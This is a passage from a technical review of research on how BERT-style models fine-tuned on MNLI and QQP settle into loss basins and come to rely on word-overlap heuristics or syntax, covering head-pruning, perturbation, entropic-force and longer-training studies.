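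In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons to multiply three of its 40 inputs, each either 1 or −1, without being told which three. Throughout training, they measured the network's effective size, the number of neurons in the smallest subnetwork that made the same predictions as the whole. When the network began to generalize, its effective size dropped by orders of magnitude, to 6 or 8 neurons. Those neurons had been inactive while the network was memorizing, then grew rapidly while the rest faded. Merrill and colleagues interpret this as a competition in which a small generalizing circuit replaces a large one that does not generalize.

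If BERT worked this way, subnetworks that generalize and subnetworks that do not should use mostly different heads. They did not. Bhaskar and colleagues found nine attention heads that appeared in all 24 subnetworks, including the 12 that had lost nearly all ability on HANS. If pruning chose heads at random, the expected number of heads shared by just the 12 smaller subnetworks would be

144 × 0.3¹² ≈ 0.00008.

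This comparison makes the result look more surprising than it is, since every pruning run was designed to preserve the same model's predictions and would keep any head that matters for them. The heads in the failing subnetworks were also common in the subnetworks that partly generalized, which is more informative. How often a head appeared at one pruning level had a correlation of 0.82 with how often it appeared at the other.

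Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the heuristic core. Four of them attend mainly from a word in one sentence to the same word in the other, which is what a network needs to detect shared words. Other heads attend to the previous or next word, or to the marker that separates the sentences. Five of the nine also belong to the core of their QQP model. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that BERT may already have heads for matching words before fine-tuning, but they did not test this.

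### Removing the shared heads

If the core only drove a shortcut, removing it should make the model rely less on shared words and raise its accuracy on HANS. Bhaskar and colleagues removed the heads from the full model one at a time, then three early ones together. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Heads removed | MNLI | Subject-object swap | Prepositional phrase | Clause after "if" | Clause after a verb such as "believed" |
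|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| All three of these | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |

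Removing the three early heads lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on MNLI, but from 86.7% to 3.6% on subject-object swaps. The parts of the network that handle swaps must therefore depend on the early heads. A network cannot detect that "the doctor" has changed from subject to object unless it first matches the two mentions. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model learns to use syntax by adding heads that build on simple word-matching features. The result is evidence against a separate syntactic circuit that competes with the shortcut, because such a circuit should still work without the heads that the shortcut uses.

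They also describe the losses as more than additive, which would suggest that the three heads partly stand in for one another. On subject-object swaps, the separate losses add up to 75.8 points and the joint loss is 83.1. But on the two subcases with clauses, the joint loss is smaller than the sum.

Removing the three heads does not show that they cause the shortcut. The model scores 3.6% without them, which means it still answers "entailment" for 96% of the swapped pairs. Either other heads also detect the shared words, or the model tends to answer "entailment" when it finds no sign of a difference.

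The four core heads in layers 8 to 10 have much less effect on swaps, at most 2.2 points each. Removing head 10 in layer 10 raised accuracy on clauses after "if" by 8.1 points, so that head may partly support the shortcut.

### How the subnetworks grow during training

The competing-circuits account also predicts that the effective size falls when a model starts to generalize. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this on copies of the model saved during fine-tuning. They pruned each copy by increasing amounts, in steps of 5%, and looked for the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy on a given test was within 3 points of the full copy's.

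On MNLI the effective size stayed about the same throughout. On HANS it rose sharply as HANS accuracy began to rise, the opposite of what Merrill and colleagues found. Every subnetwork of the checkpoint saved just before this rise already contained the nine core heads. This is consistent with the network first learning the word-matching core and then adding heads to it.

Part of the increase follows from how the measure is defined. Early in training, the model gets almost none of these HANS examples right, so a tiny subnetwork that gets none right counts as a match. Once the model does better, a matching subnetwork must do better too, so the measure would rise whenever the new ability needs heads outside the smallest MNLI subnetwork. But it would not rise if a compact syntactic circuit had taken over, so the result still favours the shared-core explanation.

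Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the work on RoBERTa and GPT-2. RoBERTa gave similar results, with 11 shared heads, and its effective size on HANS also grew with accuracy. The model scored 99.4% on subject-object swaps, and removing any one shared head lowered this by at most 9.6 points. GPT-2, which reads text only from left to right, fits the account less well. It did poorly on most of HANS, and on clauses after "if" its smaller subnetworks did better on average than its larger ones (33.9% against 26.9%). Removing a shared head sometimes raised accuracy on these pairs by as much as 10 points and sometimes lowered it by 13. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 may also have learned shortcuts for recognizing contradictions, and they caution against applying their results to much larger models.

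### How early heads and late differences fit together

A part of the network can be essential to a strategy even if it doesn't differ between runs. Suppose that run A computes g_A(h(x)) and run B computes g_B(h(x)), where h is the word-matching features that both runs share in their early layers, and g_A and g_B are what each run does with those features later. Exchanging h between the runs changes nothing, as Brown and colleagues found for early layers, but removing h damages both runs, as Bhaskar and colleagues found for early heads. Joining the runs partway through g gives the last layers of one run intermediate results that they cannot use, which would explain why late joins between groups lose accuracy.

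The two studies are compatible, but they do not confirm each other. If they describe the same mechanism, the heads the model adds as it learns syntax should lie mostly in late layers. The stitching test could also miss differences in early layers. Removing head 0 in layer 4 lowers performance by 0.4 points on MNLI but by 41.3 points on subject-object swaps, so two runs could differ greatly in that head and a stitching test on MNLI would barely detect the difference.

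Neither study tested whether the runs in the lexical cluster lack the added heads. Bhaskar and colleagues analysed one BERT model from outside the 100 runs, and Brown and colleagues compared whole layers rather than individual heads. Pruning runs from both clusters and comparing the remaining heads would test this directly. If the lexical runs had only the core, their effective size on HANS should stay small. If they had the added heads but made little use of them, the clusters would differ in how strongly those heads affect the answer.

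*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) compared heads across seeds in a much smaller setting, a 51-million-weight model trained from scratch with six seeds on simple stories and a task that required recalling a code word from earlier in the text. In one of the models, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy on the recall task from 84% to 15%, and removing heads in the last two layers did almost nothing. In another, removing the same four heads cut accuracy from 53% to 25%, and removing four heads in the last two layers cut it to 27%. The second model, which also used late heads, reached 66% on a harder version of the task with longer gaps and distracting text, compared with 33% for the first.

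A shared core with added heads would produce this pattern, but the evidence comes from two models, and Xu did not check whether removing four other first-layer heads would have hurt the second model just as much.

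## When a run's basin is settled

A fine-tuning run's basin is settled once the run will end up linearly connected to the same group of runs whatever training examples come next. Its strategy may settle at a different time, when further training no longer changes how it answers a diagnostic set such as HANS. HANS-LO scores vary so much within the syntax-aware cluster, up to 55%, that a run could join that cluster early and still gain or lose many points on HANS afterwards.

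Researchers have tried two methods to find when a run's basin is settled. Juneja and colleagues saved runs partway through training and checked whether they changed clusters. Others copied a partly trained network, disturbed one copy, and checked whether the two copies still ended up connected.

All the BERT runs start out linearly connected, because at first they differ only in the classifier head. The label scores are linear in the head's weights and the loss is convex in the scores, so the convexity gap between any two runs is zero before fine-tuning. The barriers between finished runs must therefore arise during fine-tuning. But a run's basin may be settled before any barrier is measurable, because the early examples could send the run toward one group while it is still well connected to the other.

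### Following QQP runs through training

Juneja and colleagues wanted to know whether runs in the smaller cluster only needed more training to move to the larger one. They saved each of their 100 QQP runs at steps 15,000, 25,000 and 34,110, the end of training. At each stage they measured the convexity gaps between the runs on QQP validation data and clustered the runs.

Runs near the boundary in the smaller cluster tended to drift toward the larger cluster. Runs near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the basins are distinct local minima that can trap a run, and that a run's final strategy may be detectable early in training.

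The evidence that a run's basin is settled early is weak. By step 15,000, each run was 44% of the way through training and had seen every training pair at least once, since one pass through the QQP training data takes 11,370 steps. The experiment does not cover the first 15,000 steps, which include the period when the learning rate is highest and a run can move furthest.

The learning rate also limits how much a run can move later. It rises during the first tenth of training and then falls in a straight line to zero. After a fraction s of training, the share of the total learning rate still to come is

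(1 − s)² / 0.9, for s of at least 0.1.

This is about 35% at step 15,000 and 8% at step 25,000, so runs would tend to stay where they are late in training even if no barrier held them there. Frankle and colleagues ruled this out for image classifiers by restarting the training schedule. Juneja and colleagues did not do this, and they did not train any QQP run beyond the usual three passes. Their result therefore describes the second half of an ordinary run and leaves open whether a much longer run would change clusters.

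A run's position in the clustering also depends on the other runs, so a run could appear to drift because the others had moved. The computing time that Juneja and colleagues report covers one comparison of all the runs at each stage and none between stages. Measuring the gap between a run at step 15,000 and the same run at the end of training would show more directly whether it had left its basin.

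The experiment used only QQP, where the clusters differ by about one point of F1 on the diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP. Even a run trapped in one QQP cluster would therefore behave much like a run in the other. On MNLI, where the clusters differ much more, Juneja and colleagues compared only finished runs, taken from McCoy and colleagues.

Juneja and colleagues propose predicting a run's final strategy early in training, but they did not test this. They are optimistic because runs tend to stay in the same cluster late in training and because convexity gaps on the training data also predict HANS-LO accuracy. A proper test would assign new runs to clusters at an early step and measure how well the assignments predict their final diagnostic scores. By the published figures, comparing one new run with 100 reference runs would take one to two GPU-hours, while fine-tuning a QQP run takes about five.

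### Do barriers keep growing?

Juneja and colleagues report that the trapped runs become increasingly disconnected from the others as training continues. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found a similar trend in language models fine-tuned with LoRA, which restricts training to small, simple changes to the weights. The barrier between pairs of these models grew with training time but stayed below 0.35 even when the models had heavily overfitted their training data. The paper suggests that the barrier stayed low because LoRA keeps the models in the basin of the pretrained network.

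A student project by Thaman, *Effects of Pre-training and Fine-tuning Time on the Linear Connectivity*, reports the opposite. Thaman fine-tuned BERT and two sizes of RoBERTa on a tenth of MNLI and a tenth of QQP, using two seeds. The convexity gap between the seeds shrank during fine-tuning for every model on both datasets. For BERT, it fell by 0.49 on MNLI and by 0.01 on QQP.

These measurements are doubtful. Thaman also computed an "improved" gap, defined as the largest convexity gap on any sub-segment of the line. The convexity gap already covers every sub-segment, so the two measures must be equal. Yet the reported changes for BERT on MNLI are 0.49 and 0.39, which suggests errors of at least 0.1. Training was also unusually long, at 160,000 steps, or about 150 passes over the small dataset instead of the usual three. With only two seeds, the project cannot show whether a run changes clusters.

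### Copying a run and disturbing one copy

Following a run shows where it went but not whether it could have gone elsewhere. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested this by adapting the copying experiment of Frankle and colleagues. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a starting network, either random or pretrained.
2. Train it for t steps.
3. Make two copies and add a small disturbance to the weights of one.
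4. Train both copies to the end on the same examples in the same order, with all other random choices identical.
5. Measure the barrier on the straight line between the two finished networks.

If the barrier is near zero, the disturbance did not change the basin. Repeating the procedure with different values of t shows when the network becomes stable, and varying the size of the disturbance shows how stable it is. Kwok and colleagues checked that two undisturbed copies finish with exactly the same weights, so any difference must come from the disturbance.

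They used two kinds of disturbance. One moves the weights in the direction that training on an extra batch of examples would move them, which resembles the ordinary randomness of training. The other adds random numbers to the weights. They expressed the size of both relative to the weights of a randomly initialised network, so a disturbance of 0.01 is about 1% of the size of those weights. They measured the barrier on the training data at 11 points along the line.

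In the original experiment, the two copies see different examples from step t to the end, whereas here they differ by a single disturbance. Kwok and colleagues compared the two methods on an image classifier and found that the barrier from a single disturbance, scaled to match one training step, was a lower bound on the barrier from different training orders. If one small disturbance sends the copies into different basins, ordinary randomness would probably do so too. But copies that stay in the same basin after one disturbance could still end up in different basins after thousands of different batches.

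For an image classifier trained from random weights, disturbing one copy by 0.01% at the very start produced a large barrier, and even changing a single weight was enough. After 0.5% of training, disturbances of the same size had much less effect, and halfway through, it took a disturbance of about 10% to produce a barrier. Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other did not lower the barriers.

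Kwok and colleagues found that pretraining made image classifiers much more stable. They pretrained a network on photographs in 100 classes, then fine-tuned it on photographs in 10 classes. When fine-tuning started from a late pretraining checkpoint, disturbances of up to 1% left no measurable barrier, even almost at the start of fine-tuning.

### Results for BERT

In their language experiments, Kwok and colleagues used MultiBERT, a public set of BERT models pretrained from different seeds, with copies saved during pretraining. They fine-tuned the copies saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 pretraining steps, the last of which is the finished model, on five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The table gives test accuracy after fine-tuning for one of the two pretraining seeds they used.

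| Task | What the model judges | Training examples | 20,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 2,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 105,000 | 84% | 89% | 91% |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 67,000 | 88% | 91% | 92% |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is acceptable English | 8,500 | 72% | 77% | 84% |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | 3,700 | 77% | 83% | 85% |
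| RTE | Whether one text entails another | 2,500 | 64% | 64% | 66% |

At every stage of pretraining, disturbing a copy earlier in fine-tuning led to a larger barrier at the end. As in the QQP experiment, runs became harder to move as fine-tuning went on, and this result extends the finding to the earliest steps, which were the most sensitive. The size of the disturbance also mattered more for BERT than for the image classifiers.

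Longer pretraining did not reliably make BERT more stable. On QNLI and RTE, the fully pretrained model had the largest barriers, although it was also the most accurate after fine-tuning. Kwok and colleagues suggest that it may have overfitted the pretraining data and become brittle. They cite its lower accuracy on these two tasks before fine-tuning (e.g. 44% on QNLI, compared with 54% for the model with the least pretraining). This is weak evidence, because the two-label classifier head is still untrained at that point, so its predictions are guesses and the score depends largely on which label it predicts more often.

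The finding extends beyond BERT. In an image transformer, an extra round of training on labelled photographs before fine-tuning made the barriers about ten times as large. Kwok and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a left-to-right language model with about a billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. They started from versions pretrained on 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier and larger disturbances again led to higher barriers, and so did longer pretraining.

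The pretrained model also affects how much the fine-tuning seed changes behaviour. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* fine-tuned seven small models with 14 seeds each on an artificial geometry task, and only the models of borderline quality varied much across seeds.

### What the copying experiment leaves open

Kwok and colleagues left out MNLI and QQP because of the computing required, and they did not use HANS or any other diagnostic set. Their results therefore cannot show when runs split into the lexical and syntax-aware clusters. RTE is the closest of the five tasks to MNLI because it also tests entailment, but it has only 2,500 training examples, fewer than 1% of MNLI's, and the fine-tuned models answered only about two thirds of the test examples correctly.

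The design also differs from a comparison between seeds because the two copies share a classifier head and data order, while both vary across McCoy and colleagues' runs. A barrier between the copies shows that a small perturbation can change where a run ends up, but it does not show where the run would have ended up with another seed.

A barrier between two copies also does not show that finished runs fall into a few groups. Each disturbance might instead lead to its own slightly separate place. Testing this would require training many copies from the same point and measuring the gap between every pair, as in the comparison of the 100 MNLI runs.

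The barriers seem to reflect differences in how the networks process text. On QNLI and MRPC, pairs of copies with higher barriers between them also had less similar internal representations near the output, measured by a version of CKA. The barriers are therefore less likely to come only from storing the same solution in different ways. But two networks can represent sentences differently and still use the same strategy on syntax.

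The step at which a run's basin becomes fixed also depends on the size of the disturbance, because a run can be stable against a 0.1% disturbance and unstable against a 10% one. To find when an MNLI run settles, one would have to copy it at several steps, train the copies on different data orders, and record how often they finish in the same cluster. The basin would be settled at the step after which nearly all of them do.

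### Distance and barriers disagree

Euclidean distance grouped the MNLI runs about as well as the convexity gap did, so the clusters may reflect distance alone rather than barriers. The copying experiment is also relevant to this question.

Kwok and colleagues found a strong link between distance and barriers in image classifiers trained from random weights, but little or none in fine-tuned BERT, where the two were almost uncorrelated on QNLI and CoLA. The link was clearer in OLMo, so its weakness in BERT does not hold for all language models.

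After fine-tuning on the ten-class photographs, two copies of their image classifier were about 39 units apart when the disturbance had been 0.001% and about 40 when it had been 1%. Nearly all of that distance built up during training, but the barrier was zero in both cases, so the copies stayed in the same basin.

Distance and barriers barely correlate on QNLI and CoLA, which is evidence that distance alone doesn't determine barriers in BERT on those two tasks. This doesn't settle whether it does on MNLI, because the experiments differ in several ways. Juneja and colleagues measured the convexity gap on validation data between runs with different seeds, while Kwok and colleagues measured barrier height on training data between copies that differed by one push. If most pairs of copies ended up about equally far apart, as the image classifiers did, distance would be unlikely to predict their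 barriers.

### Why a run might stay although a way out exists

Curved paths of low loss join runs that score low on HANS-LO to runs that score high, so a run could in principle move from one group to the other without its MNLI loss rising. This raises the question of why basins would trap runs. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) argue in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that randomness in training keeps networks from following such paths.

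Their explanation concerns the shape of the valley around the path. Suppose the valley's floor is level but its walls are steeper in the middle than at the ends. Without shaking, a ball could rest anywhere on the floor. With constant shaking, it keeps climbing the walls and sliding back, and each slide also pushes it slightly toward where the walls are less steep, so over time it drifts toward the wider ends. In training, the shaking comes from estimating the slope of the loss from small batches of examples.

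Di Carlo and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Let y be the position along the valley, x the distance from its floor, and

V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²

the loss, where g(y) measures how steep the walls are at y. With noise of strength T, the average of x² settles at T/g(y). The average force along the valley is then

−½ g′(y) × T/g(y) = −(T/2) × g′(y)/g(y),

where g′(y) is the rate at which the steepness changes. (Di Carlo and colleagues omit the factor ½, which doubles the force but does not change its direction.) The force points toward smaller g, and it disappears when T is zero. They call it an entropic force because, as in statistical physics, it comes from random motion and not from a slope in the energy, here the loss. T is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

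In the long run, the ball's chance of being at y is proportional to 1/√g(y). If the walls are four times as steep in the middle as at the ends, the ball is half as likely to be at a given point in the middle as at a given point at the ends. One such steep direction would barely confine the ball, but a neural network has many. With 20 of them, all changing in the same way, the chance would fall by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, so the ball could almost never cross the middle even though the path is level.

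To test this on real networks, Di Carlo and colleagues trained several image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random weights and found curved low-loss paths between them. Along each path the loss stayed level or fell below its value at the ends, but the curvature of the loss, which corresponds to the steepness of the walls, rose sharply toward the middle. They then continued training networks from points partway along a path, moving each network back to the nearest point on the path every 15 steps. The networks drifted toward the nearer end, even along a stretch where this raised the loss.

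The drift was faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, as one would expect if noise causes it. It was also faster with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, than with plain gradient descent. BERT's fine-tuning uses a variant of Adam.

The experiment shows a push along the path, away from the middle. It does not show that a network would return to its original place without the correction every 15 steps, because uncorrected networks left the path in other directions.

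Di Carlo and colleagues also repeated the copying experiment of Frankle and colleagues and measured the curvature between the finished copies. Curvature still rose between copies that had shared enough training for the loss barrier to nearly vanish. They found the same on CIFAR-100, and suggest that loss barriers determine a run's region early in training, while entropic forces matter more later.

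If the same holds for BERT, a run could be confined to a smaller region than its basin, since two runs with no barrier between them might still be separated by a rise in curvature. This could help explain why runs in the syntax-aware cluster keep such different HANS-LO scores. But Di Carlo and colleagues studied only image classifiers trained from random weights and did not test how their networks generalize to unfamiliar data. Juneja and colleagues did not measure curvature along the curved path they found between two MNLI runs. Measuring it would test this explanation, because a level path with no rise in curvature would rule it out for that pair.

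The noise also fades during BERT's fine-tuning as the learning rate falls to zero, and the entropic force fades with it. Late in training, a run may stay in its basin simply because its steps have become too small for it to leave.

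## When a run's behaviour on syntax is settled

Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stops improving after a few epochs (passes through the training data) of fine-tuning, but accuracy on HANS can keep rising for much longer. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) first reported this in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, and Bhaskar and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own BERT. The 100 MNLI runs stopped after three epochs, so some may have stopped while their treatment of syntax was still changing. The late rise in HANS accuracy is hard to reconcile with Juneja and colleagues' suggestion that a run's final strategy may be detectable early, unless a run can change its strategy without leaving its basin.

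### Twenty epochs instead of three

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI for 20 epochs with five seeds, keeping the checkpoint from each run that scored highest on ordinary validation pairs. MNLI accuracy levelled off around the third epoch, while HANS accuracy rose until about the tenth. The final models averaged 84.5% on MNLI and 62.5% on all of HANS. An earlier BERT model trained by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen scored 84.0% and 53.8%.

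Most of the gain came from the lexical overlap examples, where the models averaged 75.8% over both halves of the test. They could score at most 100% on the half where the heuristic is right, so they averaged at least 51.6% on the other half, HANS-LO, compared with 28% for the 100 runs. Scores on the subsequence and constituent examples stayed near chance, at 52.7% and 59.1%.

Tu and colleagues attribute the late gains to rare counterexamples in the training data. They counted 727 MNLI training pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had counted only 261, probably because they matched words differently. About 85% of the 727 are counterexamples to the lexical overlap heuristic in particular, which fits the pattern of gains.

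To test the explanation, they removed the non-entailment pairs with the largest share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise, then fine-tuned again. HANS accuracy fell as they removed more of these pairs, but didn't change when they removed equal numbers of random pairs. After they had removed 6.4%, apparently of the whole training set and so about 25,000 pairs, most of the pretrained models did no better on HANS than models without pretraining. The test shows that late success on HANS depends on pairs with high overlap. However, 25,000 is far more than 727, so in most of the removed pairs only some of the hypothesis words appeared in the premise.

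The models also learned these pairs slowly. Tu and colleagues found that the training loss on non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Validation accuracy on such pairs levelled off around epoch 10, compared with epoch 5 for all pairs.

Simple arithmetic suggests why. The 727 counterexamples make up 0.19% of the training set, so a batch of 32 pairs contains one about every 17 steps. A model that gives each of them only a 5% chance of having the right label has a loss of 3.0 on those pairs, which adds

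0.0019 × 3.0 ≈ 0.006

to the average training loss. A run that stopped making these mistakes would therefore lower its loss by less than 0.01. While the model is still learning from the other 99.8% of the data, this is a weak push. McCoy and colleagues give an example of what three epochs leave unlearned. In one MNLI validation pair, a character leaves a horse called Whitebelly behind and borrows another called Gray Cloud, and the hypothesis swaps the two horses. All 100 runs got it wrong.

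### Dropping a shortcut without learning syntax

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, compared models after one epoch and after six. They fine-tuned each model six times, with different seeds and two learning rates, and reported medians. Their measure of reliance on shared words is

HEUR = a − b,

where a is accuracy on the lexical overlap examples that the heuristic gets right and b is accuracy on those it gets wrong. A model that always follows the heuristic has a HEUR of 100, and a perfect model has a HEUR of 0.

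A model that guesses also has a HEUR of 0, so HEUR alone doesn't show whether a model has learned anything in place of the shortcut. A model answers "entailment" on a% of the pairs where that is correct and on (100 − b)% of the pairs where it is wrong. The difference, a + b − 100, measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of pair. The table gives both measures after one and six epochs. The last column is calculated from the published medians.

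| Model | MNLI accuracy | a (heuristic right) | b (heuristic wrong) | HEUR | a + b − 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-mini (11 million weights) | 71.8 → 76.0 | 95.1 → 63.7 | 3.8 → 35.3 | 91.3 → 28.4 | −1.1 → −1.0 |
| BERT-base | 83.8 → 84.5 | 97.3 → 62.0 | 3.6 → 43.5 | 93.7 → 18.5 | 0.9 → 5.5 |
| BERT-large | 84.9 → 85.8 | 91.1 → 82.6 | 27.6 → 68.0 | 63.5 → 14.6 | 18.7 → 50.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.9 → 87.1 | 99.4 → 98.0 | 9.7 → 76.8 | 89.7 → 21.2 | 9.1 → 74.8 |
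| RoBERTa-large | 87.8 → 89.3 | 99.8 → 99.6 | 81.4 → 92.4 | 18.4 → 4.2 | 81.2 → 92.0 |

Bandel and colleagues conclude that models adopt the lexical overlap heuristic early in training and abandon it later, and that larger models rely on it less. HEUR fell for all five models, while MNLI accuracy rose by at most 4.2 points. But the smaller BERT models abandoned the heuristic without replacing it with a better method. BERT-mini ended with a much lower HEUR but could not tell pairs where the heuristic works from pairs where it fails. BERT-base gained 40 points of accuracy where the heuristic fails and lost 35 where it works, so most of the change was a general shift toward answering "non-entailment". RoBERTa-base did learn to tell the pairs apart, and it kept nearly all its accuracy where the heuristic works.

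Among the 100 runs, a general tendency to predict "non-entailment" explained little of the variation on HANS-LO, but after six epochs a high HANS-LO score can come from that tendency. Tu and colleagues' results for BERT-base look better, at 75.8% over both halves compared with the 53% that Bandel and colleagues' medians imply. The difference may come from the longer training, or from the different software and choice of copies.

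One of Bandel and colleagues' results goes against the trend. They trained ELECTRA, a language model pretrained to spot words that another model had substituted, to judge whether a passage answers a question, and tested it on 365 questions that share most of their words with the passage. The large version's HEUR was 18.1 after one epoch and 18.8 after six, a difference of about one question. A copy from the middle of the first epoch had a HEUR 3.7 points higher than at the end of training, and they suggest that the model had adopted the heuristic and dropped it before the first epoch was over. This is weak support, because 3.7 points is only about six or seven questions on such a small test. RoBERTa-large's 81.4% on HANS-LO after one epoch is better evidence that a strong pretrained model can overcome the shortcut early.

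### Late changes in transformers trained from scratch

Transformers that start from random weights can change their strategy even later. The standard test, designed by McCoy, Frank and Linzen, has a network turn a statement into a question. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a network that follows sentence structure produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A network that moves the first auxiliary verb starts its question with "Doesn't". Both rules fit every question in the training data.

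Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained networks of five depths on this task, with ten seeds at each depth, for 300,000 steps (24 epochs). The training loss was flat after about 10,000 steps. When they stopped training at the peak of ordinary validation accuracy, networks of the best depth averaged under 40% on sentences where the two rules disagree. When they trained to the end, the average reached at least 80%, and several seeds came close to 100%. They call this late improvement structural grokking. It occurred in most networks of medium depth but in few or none of the shallowest and deepest, although all depths reached similar training losses.

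*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) followed the same task in more detail, with 50 seeds. Soon after the training loss converged, every run scored 0% on the sentences that distinguish the word-order rule from the structural rule, which means they were all following word order. Some runs then moved to the structural rule, and many swung widely back and forth, in some cases until the end of training. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences stayed stable throughout.

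To measure the swings, Qin and colleagues tested each run every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the changes:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_{t−1}|,

where Acc_t is accuracy at test t and |T| is the number of tests, about 150. A run that jumps once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a TV of 1/150, or 0.007, and a run that moves by 20 points between every two tests has a TV of 0.2. A stable run by this measure can still have made one late change.

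Runs with a low TV ended near 0% or near 100%, while the scores of runs that ended in between were mostly still fluctuating. If the BERT runs behaved the same way, the many HANS-LO scores between 5% and 55% could come from runs that had not yet settled on a strategy. Testing this would require checkpoints saved during fine-tuning, but McCoy and colleagues released only the finished models.

BERT may not behave the same way. Every BERT run starts from the same pretrained weights, which might keep the runs in one basin, whereas a network trained from scratch starts with different random weights in every layer for each seed. Pretraining on ordinary text may also already have taught BERT much of what these small networks learn late. Qin and colleagues describe experiments in which transformers pretrained on Wikipedia or on conversations with children followed the structural rule after fine-tuning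 on the question task. The data differ too. The artificial language has 72 words and none of its training questions contradicts the word-order rule, so the late change cannot come from rare counterexamples like those in MNLI. Qin and colleagues trace it to other training sentences, which the network only has to copy.

### Three epochs, five epochs and an unexplained gap

The BERT that Bhaskar and colleagues studied did much better on subject-object swaps than any of the 100 runs, but it fell within the range of those runs on three other kinds of pair.

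| Subcase | 100 runs, lowest to highest | 100 runs, mean | Model of Bhaskar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 0–66% | 19% | 86.7% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4–76% | 41% | 73.5% |
| Clause after "if" or "unless" | 14–70% | 41% | 33.0% |
| Clause after a verb such as "said" | 2–42% | 17% | 33.4% |

Both groups used 32 pairs per step and a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Bhaskar and colleagues used the cased version of BERT, ran a different program, and trained for five epochs instead of three (61,360 steps against about 36,800). They do not state whether their learning rate fell to zero during training, as it did in the 100 runs.

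A lucky seed alone is an unlikely explanation, since 86.7% is 20 points above the best of the 100 runs and four standard deviations above their mean. Longer training is a better candidate. Results for the uncased base version of BERT rise steadily with training length:

| Source | Epochs | HANS-LO accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bandel and colleagues | 1 | 3.6% (median of 6 runs) |
| McCoy and colleagues | 3 | 28% (mean of 100 runs) |
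| Bandel and colleagues | 6 | 43.5% (median of 6 runs) |
| Tu and colleagues | up to 20 | at least 51.6% (mean of 5 runs) |

The rows come from different training recipes, and the first three epochs of a long run are not the same as a three-epoch run. If Bhaskar and colleagues had used the default schedule, their learning rate would still have been 44% of its peak at the step where the 100 runs ended with a learning rate of zero.

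Training length probably does not explain the whole gap. If the uncased models still failed every passive after six epochs, their 43.5% on HANS-LO would imply an average of about 54% on the other four subcases. The cased model did much better than that on swaps and prepositional phrases after only five epochs. Differences in casing, program or seed could each have contributed. Fine-tuning both the cased and uncased models for three and for five epochs, with ten seeds per combination, would separate most of these causes. A five-epoch run took Bhaskar and colleagues about three hours on one GPU, so the 40 runs would need roughly 100 GPU-hours.

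### Can a run keep its basin and change its behaviour?

Juneja and colleagues concluded that more training would not move the most typical runs out of the smaller cluster, but their experiment ended after three epochs and used QQP, where longer training changes BERT's behaviour much less than it does on MNLI. Tu and colleagues got 36.1% on PAWS-QQP, compared with the 33.5% Zhang and colleagues had reported earlier. They point out that QQP has only 247 counterexamples and that these are harder to learn from. When they trained models directly on about 12,000 HANS examples, accuracy quickly reached 100%, but with the same number of PAWS-QQP examples it rose slowly to around 90%. The QQP experiment was therefore very unlikely to show a late change as large as the one on HANS.

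Three epochs of fine-tuning on MNLI are too few to settle how BERT answers HANS. The evidence leaves open whether they settle which basin the model is in.

A run might change its strategy inside one basin, as the wide range of HANS-LO scores in the syntax-aware cluster suggests. This is also plausible because getting all 727 counterexamples right changes the average loss by less than 0.01. If counterexamples are as common in the validation data, each sample of 512 pairs that Juneja and colleagues used to measure barriers would contain about one. One could test this by saving a run after three epochs and again after ten, then measuring the convexity gap between the two copies, but none of the studies of longer training did so. Tu and colleagues note that the validation loss rises late in training while accuracy holds steady, but the convexity gap accounts for this by subtracting the losses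 of the two ends.

Alternatively, longer training might carry runs across a barrier. The QQP experiment gives this some support, because runs near the boundary of the smaller cluster drifted toward the larger one. A longer schedule would also make crossing easier. If the default schedule were stretched to 20 epochs, the learning rate after the third epoch would still be 94% of its peak, whereas the weights of a three-epoch run have stopped changing by then. The weights of the 100 runs are public, so one could continue training the 12 lexical runs and see whether they join the other cluster as their HANS-LO scores rise. The restart would need care, because a sudden return to a high learning rate could itself push a run out of its basin.

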